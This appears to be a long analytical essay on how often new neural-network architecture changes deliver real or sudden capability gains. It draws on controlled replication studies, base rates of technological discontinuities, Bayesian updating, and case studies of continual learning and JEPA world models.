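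| Metaculus forecasters: first public release around June 2027 | Not yet due; early if Astra counts | Depends on whether recurrent depth counts | None forecast |
| Lunt: text reasoning through 2027 | Right so far | Right so far | None forecast |
| Lunt: language models reach a plateau by the end of 2027 | A year left | Blames too few steps and no recurrence | Wrong so far |
| Astra's loop caused its gains | – | Loop reported, details secret | No ablation |

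The forecast in *AI 2027* is unresolved. If developers go on to pass internal states from token to token, Astra may look like the first step, and Kokotajlo and colleagues will have been right about the direction and roughly right about the date. The bandwidth argument would still need separate support. In their scenario, neuralese arrives together with another breakthrough and thousands of AI researchers, so a superhuman programmer in 2027 would not show which of these mattered.

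Lunt's forecast of text reasoning has held up so far, but the plateau Lunt predicted has not appeared. Base models improved faster in 2026 than in the three years before, and AI produced major mathematical results on purpose. Astra's recurrence, which earlier models lacked, is a weak defense of the plateau forecast. Lunt called for a persistent internal state across tokens, which nobody has reported in Astra, and the model's depth is at most twice that of GPT-4.

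Whether recurrence caused Astra's gains is also unresolved. OpenAI has never said that it did, and The Information's source reportedly said only that Astra uses the technique.

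## How often architecture changes help in controlled tests, 2021 to 2026

Two large studies give a fairer estimate of how often new components work than well-known cases such as memory modules and looped models do. In each, researchers reimplemented many published changes to the transformer in the same codebase and trained every version with nearly the same settings.

### Google's test of 51 variants

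By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, usually with results showing a benefit, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Fedus, Narang and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They started from a transformer with 223 million parameters and trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned each variant on language understanding, summarisation and factual questions, and separately trained it to translate English into German. For most variants, they kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation close to the original.

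The results table lists 51 variants. Only 15 predicted text better than the ordinary transformer, and only seven of those had the same number of parameters and did the same amount of calculation as the ordinary transformer. Five of the seven were versions of the gated linear unit, in which a layer computes two outputs and multiplies them together. The other two were a simpler way of rescaling the numbers inside the network and a network with more but narrower layers. The gain from the narrower layers was hardly larger than the normal variation between runs.

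Most of the changes that helped were small, made the model bigger or slower, or came from people who worked in the same codebase. The last pattern suggests that a gain can depend on unreported programming details. Errors in rebuilding the designs are a less likely explanation, because when Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, all six who replied said it was correct.

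Two of the variants resemble the memory and recurrence additions that earlier predictions favored. Product key memory adds a large table of learned entries that the network looks up by content. It improved text prediction about as much as the better gated units did, but nearly doubled the number of parameters. The Universal Transformer, which repeats one layer, used almost four times as much computation as the ordinary transformer and scored 2.7 points lower on translation. "Universal Transformers", the paper that introduced it, had reported a gain of 0.9 points.

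Fedus and colleagues tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer to see whether poor settings might explain its weak result. Only two did better than the original configuration. The best one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182 after the same number of training steps. The two successful configurations made the model slightly larger and cut the number of passes from 16 to two.

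### The 2026 update and its noise floor

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter network. Their baseline already included gated linear units and the simpler rescaling, so the new changes had to beat a stronger model. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens and scored it on 12 tests, mostly of common sense, reading and general knowledge. The amount of computation differed by at most 0.13%. The paper's count of 20 modifications includes the unchanged baseline, so there were 19.

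A network's score depends partly on luck, because training starts from random weights. The noise floor is the variation that remains when nothing about the design changes. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by training the baseline three times, which gave average scores of 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The mean is 48.29% and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, is 0.208 points. A z-score expresses a result as a number of standard deviations from the mean. The best change, Softpick, scored 49.22%, so its z-score is

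z = (49.22 − 48.29) / 0.208 = 4.47.

If noise follows a bell curve, a change with no effect will fall more than two standard deviations from the mean about 5% of the time. With that cutoff, six of the 19 changes helped, six hurt and seven were within the noise. The table shows the 12 changes outside the noise and two combinations within it that went on to a larger test.

| Change | What it does | Difference at 1.2 billion (points) | z | Difference at 3 billion (points) |
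|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.9 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Moves one of the rescaling steps | +0.7 | +3.2 | Failed to train |
| QK-Norm | Rescales queries and keys before matching them | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Sandwich Norm | Adds a second rescaling step to each part of a layer | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | Uses a different nonlinear function | +0.5 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
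| Selective Attention | Lets the model screen out distracting tokens | +0.4 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with another gated unit | +0.3 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.5 | −2.5 | Not run |
| LayerScale | Starts each layer's contribution near zero | −0.9 | −4.4 | Not run |
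| Hyperconnections, simplified | Carries two streams of information between layers | −2.0 | −9.8 | Failed to train |
| Attention Residuals | Lets each layer choose which earlier layers to read | −6.1 | −29.5 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Adjusts matching scores to the length of the text | −6.2 | −29.9 | Failed to train |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token separately, so the shares needn't add up to one | −16.1 | −77.7 | −18.0 |

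Testing many changes raises the risk of a false alarm. If none of the 19 had an effect, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 19 = 0.0026, which requires a z-score of about 3. Only two gains, Softpick and HybridNorm, meet this stricter threshold.

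The correction is so strict that it discards some real effects to avoid even one false positive. If none of the 19 changes had any effect, about 0.4 of them would be expected to have a z-score above +2 by chance, but six did. Most of the six gains are therefore probably real, though small.

But three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the estimate were exact, a useless change would land as far from the baseline as HybridNorm did about 0.14% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty raises that to about 11%. The evidence for Softpick is better, because Zhao and colleagues trained it three times and the worst of those runs beat the best baseline run.

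The results also show that models can predict text almost equally well but score very differently on tests. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its test score was 16 points lower. In 2021, Fedus and colleagues had found a closer match, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between text prediction and language understanding. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with 80 billion parameters, describes loss on held-out text as a poor predictor of benchmark rankings. So a faster fall in pretraining loss, such as OpenAI's in 2026, doesn't necessarily bring an equal gain in reasoning.

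### The larger test softens the headline

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the changed versions at 3 billion parameters without adjusting the settings. HybridNorm failed under all three random starts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Of the two gains that had survived the correction, only Softpick's remained.

The other results at this size were more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them, which finished first and third, had been within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters. Softpick fell from first to sixth. At least some of the changes within the noise seem to have had effects that were too small to detect.

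All seven comparisons use the same single run of the larger baseline, so if that run was unlucky, every change would look better than it is. If the noise at 3 billion parameters is similar to the noise at 1.2 billion, bad luck could explain a difference of a few tenths of a point, but not 1.7 points.

### Two failures that run in large models

Two of the changes that did worst in this study, or close relatives of them, now run in large production models. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so if v₀ is the input and v₁, v₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, layer l receives

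h = v₀ + v₁ + … + vₗ₋₁.

Attention Residuals replaces this plain sum with a weighted one, α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁. The weights add up to one, and each layer computes its own from the earlier layers' outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, uses a version that groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. Yandex's model also uses Attention Residuals.

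Hyperconnections keep several running totals and mix them between layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced a constrained version to make training more stable. Its mixing weights form a table in which every row and column adds up to one, which stops repeated mixing from inflating the signal. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses this version in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

A matched test suggests that these companies had good reason to adopt the changes. In *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 18 and 28 billion parameters, keeping parameter counts and training compute about equal within each comparison. The scores are averages over 12 tests.

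| Design | 18 billion parameters | 28 billion parameters | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.5% | 44.6% | 1 |
| Constrained hyperconnections | 41.7% | 47.4% | 1.30 |
| Attention Residuals | 41.8% | 49.4% | 1.35 |

The last column is based on loss, not on the test scores. Qin and colleagues were promoting their own extension of Attention Residuals, which did better than the two older designs, with a gain of 1.58. They had less reason to overstate how well those designs did, although their own had to beat them.

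Differences in implementation probably explain some of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified form of hyperconnections that leaves out the mixing before each layer, so its failure is weak evidence against the published design. Their formula for Attention Residuals divides each matching score by the square root of the network's width, about 45 here, while the formula in Qin and colleagues does not. This division makes the weights more equal and may make it harder for a layer to draw mainly on particular earlier layers.

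Differences in depth are a less likely explanation, because Qin and colleagues also found gains in a 15-layer model, while the model in which both changes failed had 24 layers. The benefit may still depend on scale or on mixture-of-experts designs, since nobody has varied these separately.

### Fixed settings and a chosen sample

Both studies used fixed settings because tuning some changes more than others would make the comparison unfair. But developers have spent years finding settings that suit the ordinary transformer, so fixed settings favour it. LayerScale, for example, starts each layer's contribution at one ten-thousandth of its normal strength and may need different settings to perform as well. Giving every design, including the baseline, the same amount of tuning would be fairer, but it would take several times as much computation.

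The choice of changes, by contrast, raises the success rate. Zhao and colleagues selected changes with a published claim of benefit and at least one test at 500 million parameters or more. Ideas that never reached that stage would presumably do worse.

### What the counts mean for memory and recurrence

Most of the changes in these studies involve small parts, such as a nonlinear function or a rescaling step, whereas claims about memory and recurrence concern new kinds of computation. The 2026 study excluded designs that replace attention with a running state. Its training passages were 1,024 tokens long, too short to show much benefit from a long-term memory, and its tests involved little of the multi-step calculation that looped models do best. The baseline scored only 27% on a multiple-choice knowledge exam where guessing gets 25%, so a large gain in reasoning could hardly have shown up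 in models this weak.

Yandex's model, which is outside the range of these tests, already uses some recurrence. It mixes ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates as it processes text.

The counts are still relevant because they measure how often a published gain holds up when other people rebuild the idea. Gains from large components aren't obviously more likely to hold up, since these components have more details to get wrong. In the 2021 study, the Universal Transformer did worse than the baseline, and product key memory did better only with extra parameters. But the counts are little help in estimating how large a gain might be in the rare case where a new kind of computation works.

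### Gains that shrink or grow with scale

A test at one size can also overstate or understate a design's benefit at other sizes. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best design changed with size. On a set of language tests, the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored 66.2 against the ordinary transformer's 65.3 when both were small, but 78.3 against 81.5 at the largest size.

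The ordinary transformer gained more from added compute than any other design tested, though it wasn't the best at every size. Tay and colleagues first tried to scale up the Universal Transformer by giving it more passes, but this didn't improve its performance, so they had to make it wider instead.

The transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, seems to have grown with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of text prediction 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual changes on a small transformer, most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a predicted reduction of 21.7-fold, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

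Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and accounted for a factor of about 3,360. It breaks down as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| All other changes they included | 2.6 |

Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms. On these figures, the transformer's share is log 352 / log 3,360 = 72%, more than everything else in the table combined. The second factor raises the total to 88%, but it is a training choice, not an architectural addition.

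The 352 figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond the largest transformer in these experiments, which had 29 million parameters. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests this may be because researchers developed methods to suit growing budgets.

These gains are easier to judge as years of growth in training budgets. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, Attention Residuals' factor of 1.35 corresponds to log 1.35 / log 4.1 = 0.21 years, or about two and a half months. The transformer's estimated factor of 77 at 2017 budgets corresponds to about three years.

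Small trials could therefore miss the changes that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a method might do worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones. Studies that stop at 3 billion parameters cannot rule this out.

### How often other technologies jump

AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps in the history of technology offers a wider base rate. The study began with around ninety suggestions, according to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

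Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years' progress, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred years' progress. AI Impacts found 88 jumps from 63 events, but only ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke from a well-established pattern. On average, large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten cases of sudden technological progress, including nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, an enormous steamship and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The flight shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden record. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first plane to do so, in 1919, was already about four times as fast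 as the best liners. Similarly, a benchmark that gives no credit for partly correct answers can show a sudden jump even when the underlying ability has improved gradually.

A separate estimate, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, finds big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of these held up under closer study, about four technologies, or 8%, would have had a large and clear discontinuity. This rate covers a technology's whole history, which can span centuries. A claim about one component is closer to a claim about a single new data point, for which AI Impacts' rate was 1.4%.

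None of the architecture changes discussed here meets the ten-year standard. Even the transformer, at three years, falls well short, although that is a long time in AI.

### A defensible base rate

How often architecture changes help depends on what counts as success. Here, a sharp jump means a compute-equivalent gain of at least 4.1x, or about one year's growth in training compute.

| Result of a published architecture change | Evidence | Reasonable range |
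|---|---|---|
| A repeatable gain of any size under fair comparison | 7 of 51 changes in 2021; between 1 and 9 of 19 in 2026 | 10% to 40% |
| A sharp jump | None clearly shown in the 70 tests; the transformer is the main known example | 0.5% to 5% |

The low count for 2026 includes only Softpick, whose improvement held up after the statistical correction and in the larger model. The high count adds the six other changes that beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters, and the two that didn't beat it but worked in Qin and colleagues' tests.

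The upper end of the second range comes from the 70 tests in the two studies. If 4.2% of changes brought a sharp jump, 70 independent attempts would still have a 5% chance of producing none. The lower end assumes that the transformer was the only success among about 200 serious proposals. Nobody has counted the proposals, so 0.5% is a guess. A starting probability of 1% or 2% seems reasonable for a new claim when nothing else is known about it.

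The ranges are wide partly because the 70 tests aren't independent. Several test versions of the same idea, and a few ideas appear in both studies. Most of the changes tested are also much smaller than adding a new memory or a loop, and gains that grow with scale may not show up in small models. The Attention Residuals results show that two careful teams can disagree on whether a change helps or hurts. Testing a few dozen large components at several sizes, with equal tuning for each, would narrow the ranges more than testing many more small changes.

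## How to judge a new claim, with continual learning and world models as examples

A base rate gives a starting probability for a new claim. A short formula shows how far evidence about the particular component should move that probability.

### Updating in odds form

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The formula is

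posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

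Suppose a company claims that its new module improves reasoning at equal compute. Between 10% and 40% of published architecture changes produce a repeatable gain, so 10% is a cautious starting estimate of the chance that this module does too. The ratios in this example are invented.

1. The company reports a score 20 points above its old model's. A working module might lead to such a report 80% of the time. A useless one might do so 40% of the time, because longer training also raises scores and companies rarely publish failures. The ratio is 2, which raises the odds to 0.22 and the probability to 18%.
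2. An independent team gets the same score. The chance of this might be 90% if the module works and 30% if it doesn't, since a lucky result would vanish but a gain from longer training would not. The ratio is 3, and the probability rises to 40%.
3. The module beats the old design at matched compute. With chances of 80% and 10%, the ratio is 8, and the probability rises to 84%.

If the module failed the third test, the ratio would be 20% / 90% = 0.22, and the probability would fall to 13%, close to its starting value. The result also depends heavily on the chosen ratios.

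| Evidence so far | Sceptical ratios (1.2, 1.5, 4) | Middle ratios (2, 3, 8) | Generous ratios (3, 5, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Headline score | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| Independent replication | 17% | 40% | 63% |
| Matched-compute test passed | 44% | 84% | 96% |

Each ratio must allow for the evidence already counted. A second team that reuses the first team's code and test questions will repeat many of the same mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence.

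The probability of a sharp jump has to be calculated separately. If it starts at 1%, even the middle ratios would raise it only to 33%. Those ratios would also be wrong here, because a slightly useful module would produce a three-point gain at matched compute. Such a gain makes a small benefit more likely and a sharp jump less likely.

### Rules that the cases support

- Ask for the ablation before the explanation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model came with a theory about the brain, but its score fell by at most five points when ARC Prize replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer.
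- Ask what the comparison held equal. Looped language models do well against ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, and usually worse against ones with the same compute.
- Discount a gain on one puzzle family. The memory component that cut errors on toy stories nearly ninefold improved the prediction of ordinary text by about 4%.
- Give the diagnosis more credence than the remedy. Transformers did need more serial steps, but they learned to write those steps out and didn't need a loop.
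- Expect training to absorb a scaffold. Reasoning models back out of dead ends unprompted, which Tree of Thoughts needed a search program to do.
- Allow for a rejected idea returning at scale. Attention Residuals lost six points in a controlled test of small models, yet the large model Kimi K3 uses a version of it.

A good score is weaker evidence for a claim if there was no ablation, or if the new model and the baseline used different amounts of compute. The claim that current models lack an ability and the claim that a particular addition would provide it need separate probabilities.

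### A small claim: the Latent Lattice

*Latent Lattice Language Models* (Duggal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of internal state to a language model. Each layer has a list of numbers that carries over from one token to the next and affects what the layer attends to, what it stores and what the model predicts. This resembles, on a small scale, the token-to-token recurrence in *AI 2027*.

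In a model with 406 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the Lattice lowered perplexity from 15.41 to 14.40, or by 6.6%. As a control, Duggal and colleagues gave the ordinary transformer two improvements that others had already found, hyperconnections and a path that feeds the original input to later layers. These alone lowered perplexity to 14.22, better than the plain Lattice. Adding the Lattice lowered it to 13.61, a further 4.3%, so about a third of the 6.6% gain overlaps with the earlier improvements.

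The Lattice also helped several recurrent designs at every memory size tested, so the result is less likely to be luck. But the main comparison matches parameters and data, not training compute. Each list depends on the previous token, which usually slows training, and one variant makes three passes over the text. The main results are all perplexities, which can improve without a similar gain in reasoning.

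A reasonable estimate is a 30% to 60% chance that the Lattice predicts text better at equal training compute, and a 1% to 2% chance that it brings a sharp jump in reasoning. Another team could settle both questions by training Lattice and ordinary models with 3 and 30 billion parameters for the same time on the same chips, then testing them on multi-step problems.

In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes a related design that carries its final internal state across every token, but writes that its reasoning gains "remain to be established". A proposal without measurements is no reason to change the initial probability estimate.

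### Continual learning: the argument

Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it, without losing earlier skills. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so whatever the model learns in one session is gone in the next unless software saves it as text.

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning the main reason companies struggle to get humanlike work out of language models. Patel compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt before the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, and said no student would learn to play that way. Patel predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once they can learn continually, because copies of a model could pool what they learn in different jobs. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI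 would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Others in the field disagree mostly about the date. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way in 2026".

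Dwarkesh Patel had meanwhile moderated the forecast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected labs to release a first version of continual learning in 2026 and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He expected no runaway gains for whichever lab came first.

The best objection came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to the June essay. Greenblatt argued that models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from it, but that both gaps are a matter of degree and are shrinking. On this view, no component is missing. Greenblatt also thought that something else limited models on most useful tasks, since agents at the time failed at software work that takes a person three hours.

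Greenblatt did accept that the payoff could be enormous. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore become vastly superhuman at once, unless such learning takes more computation in a machine than in a brain.

### Titans and Nested Learning

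Google researchers have proposed an architectural remedy. *Titans* (2025) describes a model whose long-term memory is itself a small neural network that keeps training while the model reads. In simplified form, the update is

M ← αM − η∇‖M(k) − v‖².

Here M is the memory's weights, k is a key, v is the value to store under it, η sets the step size, and α sets how much of the old memory to keep. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the memory moves the opposite way. Suppose the memory is a single number, 4, and should return 10 for the key 1. With η = 0.25 and α = 1, it moves to 7, and a second reading moves it to 8.5. A surprising item produces a large error, so it changes the memory much more than a familiar one does. This update is a new form of the Neural Turing Machine's learned write operation, which language models had dropped.

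An independent test found that the memory in Titans learned little from new text. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans without access to its code. Adding the memory improved scores over attention alone, but the model still scored below an established system on film recommendations. The researchers then froze everything except the memory and trained it on new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy at filling in missing words had changed only in the fourth decimal place. Their models were small and read only 32 to 128 tokens at a time, so the result casts doubt on this approach to continual learning but doesn't rule it out.

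*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extended Titans into a design called Hope, in which some blocks of weights update often to adapt, while others update rarely to retain what they have learned. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. Removing the multi-speed memory lowered the score by 0.8 points.

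The ordinary transformer remained much better at finding facts in a long text. On one test with 16,000 tokens and many similar entries, the transformer scored 61.4% and Hope scored 14.8%. A version of Hope that kept full attention scored 60.8%.

The experiment closest to Patel's concern had a model learn to translate two unfamiliar languages one after the other. A model that relied only on its context did far worse than when it learned each language separately, while Hope with three extra memory levels avoided nearly all of this loss. Behrouz and colleagues still write that forgetting "is not 'solved' in general".

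A newer paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues describes a model that edits its own weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day cite the paper as "a major turning point". In the test Downes describes, the model repaired a deliberately broken version of itself. Repairing known damage is very different from learning a new job, so the result should change the odds only slightly.

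### Notes or weights?

If stored notes are enough, continual learning needs no new component. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks from four settings, such as one code repository or one database. They scored each task before the model could learn from it. Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping past attempts in its context as notes raised this to 49.4%, and also updating the weights by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. The notes therefore supplied about nine tenths of the gain. With notes alone, the model often skipped checking its work, and the weight updates fixed this.

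They also point to *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), in which replaying the raw history could beat purpose-built memory systems.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, reached a different conclusion about new tasks. They gave a learner 200 grid puzzles built from 25 rules and penalized it for every demonstration and wrong answer. They then froze it and measured how much of this penalty it avoided, compared with a copy that had learned nothing. The table gives results for the same small model.

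| How the model learned | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | None measurable | None measurable |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert instructions for both | 34% | None measurable |
| Weight updates that imitate the stronger model | 57% | 29% |

The two studies' results probably differ because their tasks reward different kinds of learning. Knowing where a database keeps its dates helps with the next question about that database, and can be recorded in a note. A new puzzle needs better general technique, which is harder to write down. But the stronger model's teaching is a large advantage that a worker learning alone wouldn't have, and part of the improvement came from learning to use the software. The weight updates also used a standard training method on an ordinary transformer, so even this result doesn't favour a new architecture.

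Larger systems still do poorly on long sequences of work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) presents 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and passed all five in 23.3% of tasks. The test did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

These scores don't separate learning from skill. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level would clear about 45% of levels and finish about 23% of tasks. The best system's scores are similar, but later levels may be harder, and learning may have offset the added difficulty.

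The diagnosis has a 60% to 80% chance of being right, since weak learning on the job clearly limits some kinds of work, though perhaps not most. The chance that a new component inside the network brings a sharp jump by the end of 2028 is about 2% to 6%. That is somewhat above the usual starting estimate, because several laboratories are working on the problem and the benefit could be large. Notes, longer contexts and ordinary training are more likely to supply most of the improvement.

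A good test would run two copies of one model on the same job for six months with equal compute. One copy would have the new component, and the other would have the best available notes and ordinary weight updates. The claim would hold up if, in several jobs, the first copy outperformed the second by more than a year's normal progress and kept its old skills.

### World models and prediction in an abstract space

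Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025, proposes a different addition, a world model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained at a conference in July 2026 why he considers large language models a dead end. He argues that they can't predict the consequences of their actions, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). A world model would do so by learning how an environment behaves. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody can foresee, such as the movement of each leaf, so LeCun's 2022 design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary instead.

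1. An encoder turns each video frame into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor takes the current list and an action, and estimates the next frame's list.
3. Training compares the estimate with the list that the encoder makes from the real next frame, and reduces the difference.
4. To plan, software tries many series of actions in the predictor and chooses the one that should end closest to the goal.

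If an encoder gave every frame the same list, predictions would be perfect but carry no information about the frames. Training therefore needs an extra rule that keeps the lists varied.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and had no product by June, so the evidence comes mostly from other teams. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports higher success rates than earlier JEPAs, up from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve touching and pushing objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, with planning 32 times faster. But those earlier JEPAs also predicted in an abstract space, so abstract prediction can't explain the difference. LeWAM also learns to propose actions, and trains this together with the prediction. It was only competitive with established methods for imitating demonstrated behaviour.

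In other tests, good prediction didn't guarantee good planning. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) reports that existing JEPA models were either accurate but too slow for driving, or fast but not good enough to plan with. A compressed version ran 100 times faster and came within 2.8 to 4 metres of goals about 20 metres away, but the test gave it real images of the future as goals, which a car on the road doesn't have. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) describes one developer's model of Super Mario Bros. that predicted five steps ahead well and could reach nearby goals, but couldn't reliably jump over the first major obstacle.

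The strongest objection is that language models have already started doing what LeCun says they can't. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra planned with simulators it had written itself. Those games are simple grids, so the objection has little bearing on robots, but it matters a great deal for the claim about reasoning.

The rationale for JEPA is also weaker for text. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, explains that language is already compressed, with far less irrelevant detail to discard than video. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds that, mathematically, a predicted internal state can be close to the right one and still give the wrong probabilities for the next word.

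Abstract prediction has perhaps a 30% to 60% chance of beating pixel prediction for robot planning at equal compute, and about a 1% to 3% chance of bringing a sharp jump in general reasoning by the end of 2030. A fair test would train two models on the same videos and actions with the same compute, one predicting pixels and the other abstract states, and give both the same planner. Comparing them on unfamiliar physical tasks with distant goals would settle the claim about robots. To support the claim about reasoning, a JEPA system would also have to beat a language model of equal compute on several kinds of problems, including some without images.

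### The case against relying on base rates

Base rates don't show how unevenly progress comes. Someone who bet against every new component would nearly always be right, but would have been wrong about the transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. An expensive test can also be worth running when the chance of success is low. If a component has a 1% chance of cutting the cost of a $1 billion training run by 75%, the expected saving is $7.5 million.

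AI may also make testing much faster. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an AI agent that inspects a network during training and changes its data, objective, update rule or architecture. This is the company's own account, and when an agent changes several things at once, it is harder to tell which one helped. In another reply to Patel's essay, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, arguing that automated research would produce such ideas years sooner.

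Suppose each serious proposal has a 0.5% chance of bringing a sharp jump. If people test 20 a year, the chance of at least one jump that year is about 10%. If AI agents test 2,000 equally good ones in a year, a jump is almost certain, even though each proposal still has only a 0.5% chance. Faster research should therefore raise the chance that some addition will work soon far more than it raises the chance that a particular one will.

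It would also produce many more false alarms. About ten of those 2,000 proposals would work. If 5% of the useless ones passed their test by luck, that would add about 100 false successes, so a proposal that passed once would have only a 9% chance of working. Passing a second, independent test with the same error rate would raise that to 67%.
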